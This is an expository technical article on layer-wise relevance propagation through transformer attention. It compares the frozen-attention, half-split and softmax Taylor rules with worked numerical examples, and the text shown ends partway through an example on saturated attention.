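# Relevance propagation through the softmax and the matrix products of attention

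## Relevance, attention and why the standard rule does not fit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as the score a language model gave to the next word. It works backwards from that number through the layers, dividing it at each step among the quantities that went into it. The result is one value for each input word or pixel, and ideally these values add up to the original output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the values formed a heatmap over the picture.

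Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that the standard rule does not clearly cover. The difficulty is mostly in attention, the step that passes information between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words). *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) avoids the difficulty by treating part of the attention computation as fixed numbers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead derives rules that propagate relevance through that part as well.

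### Relevance and the epsilon-rule

The relevance of a quantity inside the model is its share of the output being explained. In a language model, that output is usually an output logit, the unnormalised score the model computes for one candidate token. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the output and negative relevance as evidence against it. The backward pass starts with all the relevance on the output logit, so a logit of 12 gives 12 units to distribute.

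Most of a network consists of linear layers, in which a neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds up the products. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron's value is 4. If 2 units of relevance reach this neuron from the layers above, the standard rule divides them in proportion to the contributions. The first input receives 6/4 of the 2 units, which is 3, and the second receives −2/4 of them, which is −1. The second share is negative because that input lowered the neuron's value.

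In general, with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and neuron values $z_j$, the epsilon-rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The rule sums over $j$ because one input usually feeds many neurons and collects relevance from all of them. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. If the two contributions were 6 and −5.999, the neuron's value would be 0.001, and without ε the inputs would receive 12,000 and −11,998 units of relevance, although the neuron had only 2 to distribute. With ε = 0.01, they would receive about 1,091 and −1,091. That is still a poor explanation, and ε would absorb about 1.8 of the 2 units.

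The argument for proportional sharing is good, but it holds only in the linear case. If the neuron in the example were the model's output, its relevance would be 4 and the inputs would receive 6 and −2, the amounts by which the output would drop if we set each input to zero in turn. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from this agreement. In a purely linear network, LRP gives the same answer as deleting the inputs one by one, with much less computation. The two methods are not guaranteed to agree once the network contains products of variables or a softmax.

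### Conservation, and how little it settles

Conservation is the requirement that the relevance leaving a layer equals the relevance that entered it. If it holds at every layer, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{\text{input}} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{\text{layer } l} = \dots = f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the explained output. The 3 and −1 above satisfy it, since they sum to 2.

Real neurons often add a constant, the bias, which also receives a share of the relevance. With a bias of 1, the example neuron has the value 5 instead of 4. The inputs then receive 2.4 and −0.8, and the bias receives 0.4. Absorbed relevance is relevance that goes to a bias or to the stabiliser ε and travels no further back. Whether it breaches conservation depends on how it is counted. Bach and colleagues allow it to be spread over the inputs afterwards, which keeps the sum intact. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as one more neuron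 and regard its relevance as preserved, but the values at the input tokens then no longer sum exactly to the output logit.

Conservation is also a weak requirement. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two heatmaps that satisfy it perfectly but explain nothing. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other puts all of it on a single pixel. A rule that conserves relevance may therefore assign it to the wrong inputs. It is also possible for a rule to rank the inputs well even though it loses some relevance to a bias.

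### What attention computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the form of attention that transformers use. Each token enters the layer as a vector of numbers. Three learned linear maps turn that vector into a query, a key and a value, which are again vectors. The layer then compares the query of token $j$ with the key of every token $i$:

$$Z_{ji} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r Q_{jr} K_{ir} .$$

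These are the attention scores. The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that the next step saturates. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for token $j$ into positive attention weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{jk}}} .$$

Finally the layer averages the value vectors by these weights:

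$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip} .$$

A transformer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The original model had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that no token's output depends on the tokens after it.

Relevance at an attention output $O_{jp}$ can flow back to the tokens along two paths. The value path goes through the value vectors $V$, which the head averages. The query-key path goes through the attention weights $A$ and then the scores $Z$ to the queries and keys, which determine how much each value contributes to the average.

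### Two obstacles

The epsilon-rule can give all the relevance in a linear layer to the inputs because the weights are the same for every text. In attention, both factors in the product of attention weights and values depend on the text, as do both factors in the product of queries and keys. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8, the result is 4, and proportional sharing does not determine how much of the 4 to assign to the 0.5.

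Applying the epsilon-rule twice, each time treating the other factor as constant, counts the relevance twice. The attention weight and the value would each receive all 4 units, for a total of 8. Achtibat and colleagues prove that, up to the effect of ε, this doubles the total relevance for any matrix product of two variable factors. In a network with dozens of attention layers, the error would compound. AttnLRP corrects this with the half-split rule, which gives each factor half of the relevance.

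The softmax poses a different problem, because every attention weight depends on all the scores in its row. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the last score rises, from 0 to 1, the weights become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The weight on the top-scoring token drops although its own score has not changed. An explanation of that weight therefore has to account for the other scores in the row.

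Bach and colleagues could apply their rule directly wherever a neuron's value is a function of a sum with one term for each input. A softmax over three or more scores does not have that form. It also gives nonzero weights when every score is zero. Three scores of zero, for example, each get a weight of one third, and sharing relevance among the scores cannot account for those weights. For strongly non-linear layers, Bach and colleagues suggested approximating the function first, and AttnLRP follows that suggestion.

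### Linearisation and its bias term

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function by a flat one that has the same value and the same slopes at a chosen reference point. Write $J_i$ for the slope with respect to input $i$ at the reference point $\tilde{x}$. AttnLRP arranges the expansion as

$$f(x) = \sum_i J_i x_i + \tilde{b} .$$

Each input $i$ contributes the linear term $J_i x_i$. The remainder $\tilde{b}$ contains the constant part of the expansion and the approximation error, which makes the equation exact. As in a linear layer, input $i$ receives the fraction $J_i x_i / f(x)$ of the incoming relevance (with ε in the denominator as before), and the remainder acts as a bias and absorbs the fraction $\tilde{b}/f(x)$. If the layer is itself linear, the slopes $J_i$ are the weights, and the rule reduces to the epsilon-rule.

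For a curved function the result depends on the reference point. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ with the actual input (2, 1), where the function has the value 7:

| Reference point | Term for $x_1$ | Term for $x_2$ | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the actual input | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Every row sums to 7. When the reference point is the actual input, the inputs together receive more relevance than arrived, and the bias term receives a negative amount that offsets the excess. When the reference point is zero, $x_1$ receives no relevance, though it supplies more than half of the function's value.

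Expanding at the actual input is equivalent to gradient times input, a much older method that multiplies each quantity by the derivative of the output with respect to it. AttnLRP expands the softmax this way, and the bias term can naturally be read as the part of each weight that would be present even if all scores were zero.

The framework comes from Montavon and colleagues, who called it deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the function at a root point, an input close to the real one at which the function is zero, and multiply the slopes by the distance from that root. An ideal root for a picture of a building would be the same picture without the building. AttnLRP instead multiplies the slopes by the input itself and assigns the remainder to the bias.

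Such a derivation lends a rule less authority than it may seem, according to Sixt and Landgraf (2022) in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They proved, for networks of simple rectifying neurons, that if the reference points stay constant near the input, the procedure reduces to something like gradient times input. If the reference points may vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation. AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual input and normalisation layers at zero. There are reasons for each choice, but they do not come from the Taylor theorem, so the case for the rules has to rest on stability and on tests.

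AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through any activation function with one input and one output, since the relevance can only go to that input. It does the same when a normalisation layer divides a vector by its overall size or spread, because an expansion at the actual input would, with typical settings, leave only about a millionth of the relevance for the inputs.

### The earlier answer: freezing the attention weights

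Plain gradient times input needs no special rules, but Ali and colleagues showed that it does not conserve relevance through a transformer. In an attention head, the total relevance changes by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors. The model computes the scores from those same vectors, so the change is rarely zero, and the explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed relevances ran almost opposite to the output they were supposed to equal.

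Their solution is the frozen-attention rule, which later papers call CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. After the forward pass, the attention weights count as constants. The averaging of values is then an ordinary linear layer, with the attention weights in the role of learned weights, and the epsilon-rule (here with ε at zero) applies as it stands:

$$R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\, R_{O_{jp}} .$$

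Treating the attention weights as constants preserves conservation, avoids propagating relevance through the softmax, and requires little code. One marks the weights and the divisor in the normalisation layers as constants for automatic differentiation, then runs gradient times input on the altered network. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, trace the idea to an earlier "signal-take-all" rule for recurrent networks, in which a gate multiplies a signal and the signal receives all the relevance.

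The frozen-attention rule assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Suppose a head averages two values, 10 and 0, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, for an output of 9. The rule assigns all 9 units of relevance to the value of 10. But the query and the two keys determined those weights, and if the weights were swapped, the output would be 1. A token that helped set the weights gets no relevance for doing so in this head, though it may still receive relevance through the value path or in other layers. Researchers also cannot use the rule to find which components of a query or key mattered for the prediction.

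Researchers disagree about whether that loss makes the explanations worse. Achtibat and colleagues report better scores for AttnLRP on their tests, while You and colleagues found that the frozen-attention rule more closely matched the effect of deleting single inputs. Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts DAVE, a recent method, among those that propagate only through the value path, and *HiLRP* (2026) applies the frozen-attention rule across several families of vision transformer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that handle both images and text.

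## Splitting relevance between the two factors of a product

Any rule that propagates relevance along the query-key path has to split the relevance of two products between their factors: attention weights times values, and queries times keys. AttnLRP uses the half-split rule for both.

### The half-split rule

Each number in a head's output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$. Achtibat and colleagues first treat each summand $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ as a single quantity. The output is then a linear layer whose weights all equal one, so the epsilon-rule applies, and each summand receives relevance in proportion to its size. They then split each summand's relevance equally between the attention weight $A_{ji}$ and the value $V_{ip}$.

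Suppose a head averages the values 10 and −5 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The summands are 8 and −1, and the output is 7. If 7 units of relevance arrive, the summands receive 8 and −1. The weight 0.8 and the value 10 then get 4 units each, and the weight 0.2 and the value −5 get −0.5 each. The four shares add up to 7.

In a real head, one attention weight multiplies every component of a value vector, so it collects its halves from all components $p$. One value component feeds the output of every token $j$ that attends to token $i$, so it collects from all $j$:

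$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}} .$$

As before, ε takes the sign of the number it stabilises. With ε at zero, the formula for the values is half of the frozen-attention rule. For the same incoming relevance, tokens therefore rank in the same order on the value path under both rules, but each receives half as much relevance under AttnLRP. Any difference in ranking within the head comes from the half that goes to the attention weights.

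That half passes through the softmax to the attention scores, and there the second product needs the same treatment. A score is again a sum, $Z_{ji} = \sum_r Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the two steps give

$$R_{Q_{jr}} = \sum_i \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,Z_{ji} + \varepsilon}\, R_{Z_{ji}}, \qquad R_{K_{ir}} = \sum_j \frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,Z_{ji} + \varepsilon}\, R_{Z_{ji}} .$$

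The factor $\sqrt{d_k}$ has no effect on the shares, because $Z_{ji}$ contains it too.

### Why the epsilon-rule alone doubles the relevance

A short sum proves that the epsilon-rule, used once for each factor, counts the relevance twice. Without the halving, the attention weights together receive

$$\sum_{j,i} R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_{j,p} \frac{\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}} = \sum_{j,p} \frac{O_{jp}}{O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}} \approx \sum_{j,p} R_{O_{jp}} .$$

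The weights receive all the incoming relevance except the small amount that ε absorbs. Summing the relevance of the values adds the same terms in a different order, so the values receive the same amount, and the total is about twice the incoming relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) had already shown that matrix products break conservation when ε is zero. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to the stabilised rule.

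Rescaling the final relevances would not correct the error. A transformer adds the output of each attention layer to the vector that entered it, using a skip connection. Suppose 10 units of relevance reach this addition and split evenly between the skip connection and the attention layer. The 5 units on the skip connection stay 5, while the 5 that enter the attention layer become 10. Attention now accounts for two thirds of the relevance instead of half. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total back to 10 but leaves that proportion unchanged.

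### Where the half comes from

Conservation requires the two shares to add up to one, but not to be equal. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split in two ways, one from a Taylor expansion and one from game theory.

An attention weight of 0.5 times a value of 8 gives a product of 4. At the actual input, the slope with respect to the weight is 8, so the weight's linear term is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The value's linear term is 0.5 × 8 = 4. These sum to 8, twice the product, so the bias term is −4. Each factor gets half the relevance whether we drop the bias term and share in proportion to the linear terms, or split the bias term evenly, which leaves each factor with 4 − 2 = 2. For a product of $N$ factors, every linear term equals the whole product $f$, the bias term is $-(N-1)f$, and each factor gets $1/N$ of the relevance.

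This derivation assumes that the expansion takes place at the actual input and that the bias term does not keep its relevance. AttnLRP expands the softmax at the actual input too, but there it lets the bias term absorb relevance. The same treatment of a product would give both factors the full relevance and charge the excess to the bias, which is the doubling again. Achtibat and colleagues justify the difference by pointing out that a product is zero when its factors are zero, so that it has no constant part for a bias to represent. That is a fair reason to get rid of the bias term. The choice of reference point is harder to defend, since other points give other answers:

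| Reference point (weight, value) | Term for the weight | Term for the value | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 8), the actual input | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 8) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the two expansions that leave no remainder assigns all the relevance to one factor. The equal split comes from expanding at the actual input and correcting for counting the product twice.

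The second derivation uses the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. A player's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when that player joins, averaged over every possible joining order. Here the players are the factors, the payoff is their product, and a factor that has not yet joined counts as zero. The product stays at zero until the last factor joins, so that factor gets all the credit. With two factors, each comes last in half of the orders and therefore gets half the credit.

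The equal split depends on a baseline of zero, which is an odd choice for an attention weight because the softmax never produces zero for an unmasked token. With ten tokens, uniform attention of 0.1 would be a reasonable alternative. If the value is then introduced first, it raises the product from 0 to 0.8, and the weight adds 3.2. If the weight is introduced first, it adds nothing, and the value adds 4. On average, the weight gets 1.6 units and the value 2.4. Both derivations also let the weight vary alone, although the weights in a row must sum to one. They show that half is a consistent choice, but different assumptions could lead to a different split.

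### Positive contributions and later normalisation

Earlier attempts to run LRP on transformers mostly reused the rules for linear layers. Voita and colleagues extended the method for machine translation in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Their rule counts only positive contributions, so each input's share is its positive part divided by the sum of all positive parts. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) uses the same setting to compare how much source words contribute to hallucinated translations and to sound ones.

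If the summands are 8 and −1 and there are 7 units of relevance to distribute, the positive-only rule gives all 7 to the first summand and none to the second. Relevances that start positive stay positive, which makes it easier to compare the total influence of source and target words. However, the rule leaves out evidence against the output. When both factors of a product are variable, it doubles the relevance, as the epsilon-rule does, because the proof holds for any rule that distributes the full amount once per factor. Arras and colleagues (2025) write that this line of work restored the total by normalising afterwards.

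Chefer and colleagues made such a correction part of the propagation. They apply the unhalved rule to both factors, $u$ and $v$, and then rescale. If $S$ is the total relevance that arrived, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the totals that the two factors received, the corrected relevance of an element of $u$ is

$$\bar{R}_u = R_u \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u},$$

and likewise for $v$. In a matrix product with ε at zero, the doubling proof gives $S_u = S_v = S$. The first fraction is then one half, the second is one, and the correction reduces to the half-split rule. Achtibat and colleagues object that the normalisation does not follow from deep Taylor decomposition. For matrix products this is an objection to the derivation alone, because the two rules produce the same numbers.

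The normalisation does change how relevance is split at skip connections. If a skip connection adds 1,000 and −999 and receives one unit of relevance, proportional sharing assigns them 1,000 and −999 units. These add up to one, but each is far larger in size than the unit that arrived. After normalisation, the two sides get about 0.5 each. The method of Chefer and colleagues also differs from AttnLRP in other ways. It takes the relevance of the attention weights in each layer, multiplies it by the gradient, keeps the positive part and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. Its published results are therefore poor evidence about the half-split rule.

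### Giving everything to one factor

The frozen-attention rule is a case of signal-take-all, which researchers first developed for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and stores information in memory cells. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, multiply the signals that enter and leave the cells. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares four ways to divide relevance between a gate and its signal. Signal-take-all gives all the relevance to the signal, and halving gives half to each. The other two rules divide it in proportion to the inputs to the gate's and signal's activation functions, one using signed values and the other absolute values.

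They also gave a Taylor argument for signal-take-all, with a root point as the reference. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product can only be zero if the signal is. Expanding at the nearest such point assigns no relevance to the gate. The argument carries over to attention almost unchanged, because softmax weights are never zero either. It works even better for attention, which does not squash its values. An LSTM usually squashes its signal, which leaves a remainder in the expansion.

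The experiments mostly favoured signal-take-all. The first used a network that sorted film reviews into five sentiment classes. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and removed up to five words from each in order of relevance. Signal-take-all did about as well as the best other methods at finding the words that supported the correct class. Halving and the two proportional rules did little better than random removal.

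The second experiment used 50 tiny LSTMs, each with one memory cell and 17 parameters, trained to add two marked numbers in a sequence. The relevance of each marked number should increase with its value, and the rest of the sequence should get no relevance.

| Rule | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
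| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Halving | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional, absolute sizes | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Proportional, signed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

The results for subtraction were similar. Only signal-take-all and gradient times input assigned the right sign and size to both numbers. Signal-take-all became less accurate when the networks had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspected that these larger networks had begun to store the numbers in their gates.

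In the third experiment, the gate did carry information. An agent in a simple grid game collects coins, but the coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM without forget and output gates learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. It stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate for later coins. Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. Halving and signed proportional sharing both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. The evidence consists of a few example sequences, but the reason for the failure is clear, since the moneybag affects the prediction through the gate and signal-take-all assigns no relevance to gates.

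Attention weights resemble that input gate more than they resemble the gates in the adding task, because a token can matter by steering attention towards another. The poor scores for halving are also hard to transfer to AttnLRP, because the LSTM experiments combined halving with an activation rule that AttnLRP does not use for attention. In LRP for recurrent networks, as described in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), an activation function passes its relevance on unchanged, so even a gate that is open for every input sends half of the product's relevance back to whatever feeds it. AttnLRP's softmax rule can absorb part of that half.

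### Relevance for pairs

One can also decline to divide the product at all. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, assign relevance to pairs of inputs. Their method, BiLRP, explains models that compare two inputs $x$ and $x'$, for example two images, by a dot product. In the linear case with a learned matrix $W$, the similarity is

$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i},\, W_{:,i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'} .$$

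Each term involves one feature of the first input and one of the second, and in BiLRP it is the relevance of that pair. For deep networks, the derivation again uses a Taylor expansion but keeps the second-order terms, which describe how two inputs act together. The pair relevances add up to the similarity score if the network consists of rectifying neurons without biases.

An attention score has this form, since it is a dot product of a query and a key. BiLRP could attribute the score to pairs of features, one from token $j$ and one from token $i$. Splitting each pair's relevance equally between its two features and summing over the pairs would give the half-split rule, which can therefore be read as a summary that loses the information about which features were paired.

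The full table grows with the square of the number of neurons. Eberle and colleagues found an equivalent computation that avoids storing it at each layer, but this needs one LRP pass per component of the dot product on each side. For queries and keys of length 64, that comes to 128 passes for a single score. A head's output depends on the value as well as the query and key, so pairs would have to become triples. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) records a later use of BiLRP on text encoders, again to explain the similarity of two inputs. A table of pairs suits that purpose, but someone who wants one number per token would still have to split each pair's relevance between its two members.

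### Dependence on the order of multiplication

A different objection, from You et al., is that the half-split rule can give two explanations for the same function. Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24 units of relevance to distribute.

| Computation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

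In the first computation, $x_3$ receives half of the 24 units and the other two inputs share the rest. In the second, $x_1$ receives half. The two computations give the same output for every input, so these different splits violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24, so the three inputs are equally important when measured by deletion.

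In a proof, Arras and colleagues (2025) rewrite a product $z_a z_b$ as one half of itself plus a second half treated as a constant. The value does not change, but the derivative with respect to $z_a$ falls from $z_b$ to $z_b/2$. Gradient times input on the rewritten product then gives each factor half of the relevance. So in a network made of products and linear layers, with ε at zero, the half-split rule is gradient times input, halved at each product on the way back. Plain gradient times input gives 24 to each of the three inputs, whatever the grouping. In $(x_1x_2)x_3$, relevance passes through two products before it reaches $x_1$ or $x_2$ and one before it reaches $x_3$, which explains the 6, 6 and 12.

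The general rule of Achtibat and colleagues for $N$ factors would avoid the conflict. It gives 8 units to each input when applied to the triple product as one operation. The inconsistency appears when a program multiplies the factors in pairs and the rule is applied to each multiplication separately.

You and colleagues looked for the effect in a trained network with linear attention, a variant without the softmax, so $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ give the same output. The first grouping gives half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while the second gives half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. They built both versions with one attention layer and shared weights, and trained them to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The images had 14 × 14 pixels, which the network read as 196 tokens, and accuracy was 85%.

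AttnLRP's relevances for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores, the change in output from setting a single pixel to zero, was 0.07 for one grouping and −0.07 for the other. You et al. also ran integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. This average depends only on the function, so the results were identical for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37.

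With a correlation of 0.79, the two groupings produce noticeably different but still similar heatmaps. The near-zero agreement with leave-one-out is a more serious problem for this network, but the grouping can hardly be the main cause, because both groupings do equally badly. The negative result for integrated gradients shows that a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with the effect of deleting pixels.

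### How far the objection reaches softmax attention

Standard attention does not allow the regrouping. The softmax stands between the two products and needs the complete attention scores, so a program has to multiply queries by keys first. You and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a direct test. They suspect that standard attention may still violate implementation invariance in some other way. (Their finding that freezing the weights in BERT brings relevances closer to leave-one-out is about the softmax step and does not bear on grouping.)

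The obvious candidate is the pair of matrices that produce queries and keys. Write $x_{ja}$ for component $a$ of token $j$'s vector, with $Q_{jr} = \sum_a W^Q_{ra} x_{ja}$ and $K_{ir} = \sum_b W^K_{rb} x_{ib}$. The attention score is then

$$Z_{ji} = \sum_{a,b} x_{ja}\, M_{ab}\, x_{ib}, \qquad M_{ab} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r W^Q_{ra} W^K_{rb} .$$

Many different pairs of matrices give the same $M$ and hence the same model. To see whether they also give the same explanation, follow the relevance from the scores through the queries to the token vector, first by the half-split rule and then by the epsilon-rule, with ε at zero:

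$$R^{\,\text{query}}_{x_{ja}} = \sum_r \frac{W^Q_{ra}\, x_{ja}}{Q_{jr}} \sum_i \frac{Q_{jr} K_{ir}}{2\sqrt{d_k}\, Z_{ji}}\, R_{Z_{ji}} = \sum_i \frac{x_{ja} \sum_b M_{ab}\, x_{ib}}{2\, Z_{ji}}\, R_{Z_{ji}} .$$

The query component $Q_{jr}$ cancels, and the two matrices appear only in the combination $M$. Summing over $a$ shows that token $j$ receives half the relevance of every score in its row. The same steps for the keys give token $i$ half the relevance of every score in its column. Neither amount depends on how one factors $M$. Counting the halvings leads to the same conclusion, because moving a linear map from one side to the other does not add a product of variable factors to either route. This argument also covers the linear map that follows the head, which one can apply to the values before or after averaging them.

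The relevance of a single query component depends on how the score is factored into a query and a key. Suppose the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), ignoring the scaling. The two components contribute 3 and 2 to a score of 5. Rotating both vectors until the query lies along the first axis leaves the score at 5, but the first component now contributes all of it. If the score receives 5 units of relevance, the two query components get 1.5 and 1 units before the rotation and 2.5 and 0 after it. One advantage claimed for AttnLRP is that it can explain individual components of queries and keys, but these explanations reflect a model's particular weights as well as the function it computes.

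Even in models with a softmax, the relevance that the half-split rule assigns to a product of three variable factors can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, Mixtral 8x7b, one of the language models on which Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts, and multiplies each expert's output by a routing weight. Inside the expert, a gate $g$ has already multiplied a signal $u$, and only a linear map separates the two multiplications. If the program multiplies by the routing weight last, the rule gives that weight half of the relevance and gives $g$ and $u$ a quarter each. If it multiplies the routing weight into $g$ first, the model's output is the same, but $u$ gets half and the other two factors get a quarter each. Linear attention has the same problem, and both orders are used in practice because they require different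 amounts of computation.

Treating each triple product as one operation and giving every factor a third of the relevance would remove this dependence, but would require recognising such products in the model's code. You and colleagues propose merging larger parts of the attention computation into single units before propagating relevance. Researchers have done this for image networks by merging normalisation layers with the convolutions before them. You and colleagues leave developing such a rule for attention to future work.

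## Passing relevance back through the softmax

The half-split rule assigns half of a head's relevance to the attention weights. That half must then pass through the softmax to reach the queries and keys. The rule for this step is short, but its results are hard to judge because they depend on how large the scores are as well as on how they differ.

### Deriving the rule

Take the scores of a single query and drop the query's index, so that $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are the scores and $A_1, \dots, A_N$ the weights. The slopes of the softmax are

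$$\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i} = \begin{cases} A_i(1-A_i) & \text{if } k = i,\\ -A_k A_i & \text{if } k \neq i. \end{cases}$$

Raising a score raises its own weight and lowers all the others. In the expansion, score $i$ contributes its slope times $Z_i$ to weight $k$, and it receives the corresponding fraction of that weight's relevance:

$$R_{Z_i \leftarrow A_k} = \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i}\, \frac{Z_i}{A_k}\, R_{A_k} = \begin{cases} (1-A_i)\, Z_i\, R_{A_i} & \text{if } k = i,\\ -A_i\, Z_i\, R_{A_k} & \text{if } k \neq i. \end{cases}$$

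The $A_k$ in the denominator cancels, so this step needs no stabiliser. Summing over all weights $k$ gives the softmax Taylor rule of Achtibat and colleagues:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big) .$$

We call the bracket $D_i$. Its first term is the relevance of the token's own attention weight, and its second is the relevance that weight would get if the row's total relevance were divided in proportion to the attention weights. $D_i$ is therefore positive when the weight has more relevance than this proportional share and negative when it has less.

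The half-split rule makes this more concrete. With ε at zero, it gives $R_{A_i} = A_i g_i$, where $g_i = \sum_p V_{ip} R_{O_p} / (2 O_p)$ measures how strongly the value at token $i$ supports the explained output. The softmax rule becomes

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i A_i \Big( g_i - \sum_k A_k g_k \Big) .$$

A score receives relevance only if its token's value supports the output by a different amount than the head's average does. This is reasonable because moving attention between two equally useful tokens does not change the output.

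A score receives negative relevance when it makes the output lower than a score of zero would. This happens when a positive score increases attention to a token whose value is worse than average, or when a negative score reduces attention to a token whose value is better than average. A negative score on a token whose value is worse than average raises the output, so it receives positive relevance.

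Like any expansion at the actual input, the rule amounts to gradient times input at this layer. If $g_k$ is the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to weight $k$, the chain rule gives

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \sum_k g_k \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial Z_i} = Z_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial Z_i} .$$

In AttnLRP, the $g_k$ already include the halving at each product and the changes at other layers, so the equivalence holds for the softmax step but not for the whole network. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence and use it to simplify the computation by letting ordinary automatic differentiation handle the softmax without modification.

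### Why the rule keeps a bias term

For weight $k$, the bias term of the expansion is

$$b_k = A_k \Big( 1 - Z_k + \sum_i A_i Z_i \Big) .$$

Ali and colleagues argued that a linear decomposition should normally have no bias term. Achtibat and colleagues keep one for the softmax to account for the default weight of $1/N$ that each token gets when all $N$ scores are zero. Rules that assign the bias term's relevance to the scores can also become numerically unstable.

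The algebra partly supports their reading. The bias terms of a row always sum to one, as the default weights do, and each is exactly $1/N$ when all scores are equal. When the scores are unequal, the bias terms also contain the approximation error, so they match the default weights less closely. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give bias terms of about 0.38, 0.39 and 0.23 instead of a third each. Scores of 10 and 0 give 0.9995 and 0.0005, so the expansion treats almost all of the larger weight as a default, although that weight would have been 0.5 if the scores were equal.

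### Saturated attention

Suppose a head has two keys with scores 10 and 0, and the values at those keys are 4 and 2. The weights are about 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the output is just under 4. If we explain this output, the half-split rule gives about 2 units of relevance to the first attention weight and 2 to the first value. Here $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$, so the first score receives

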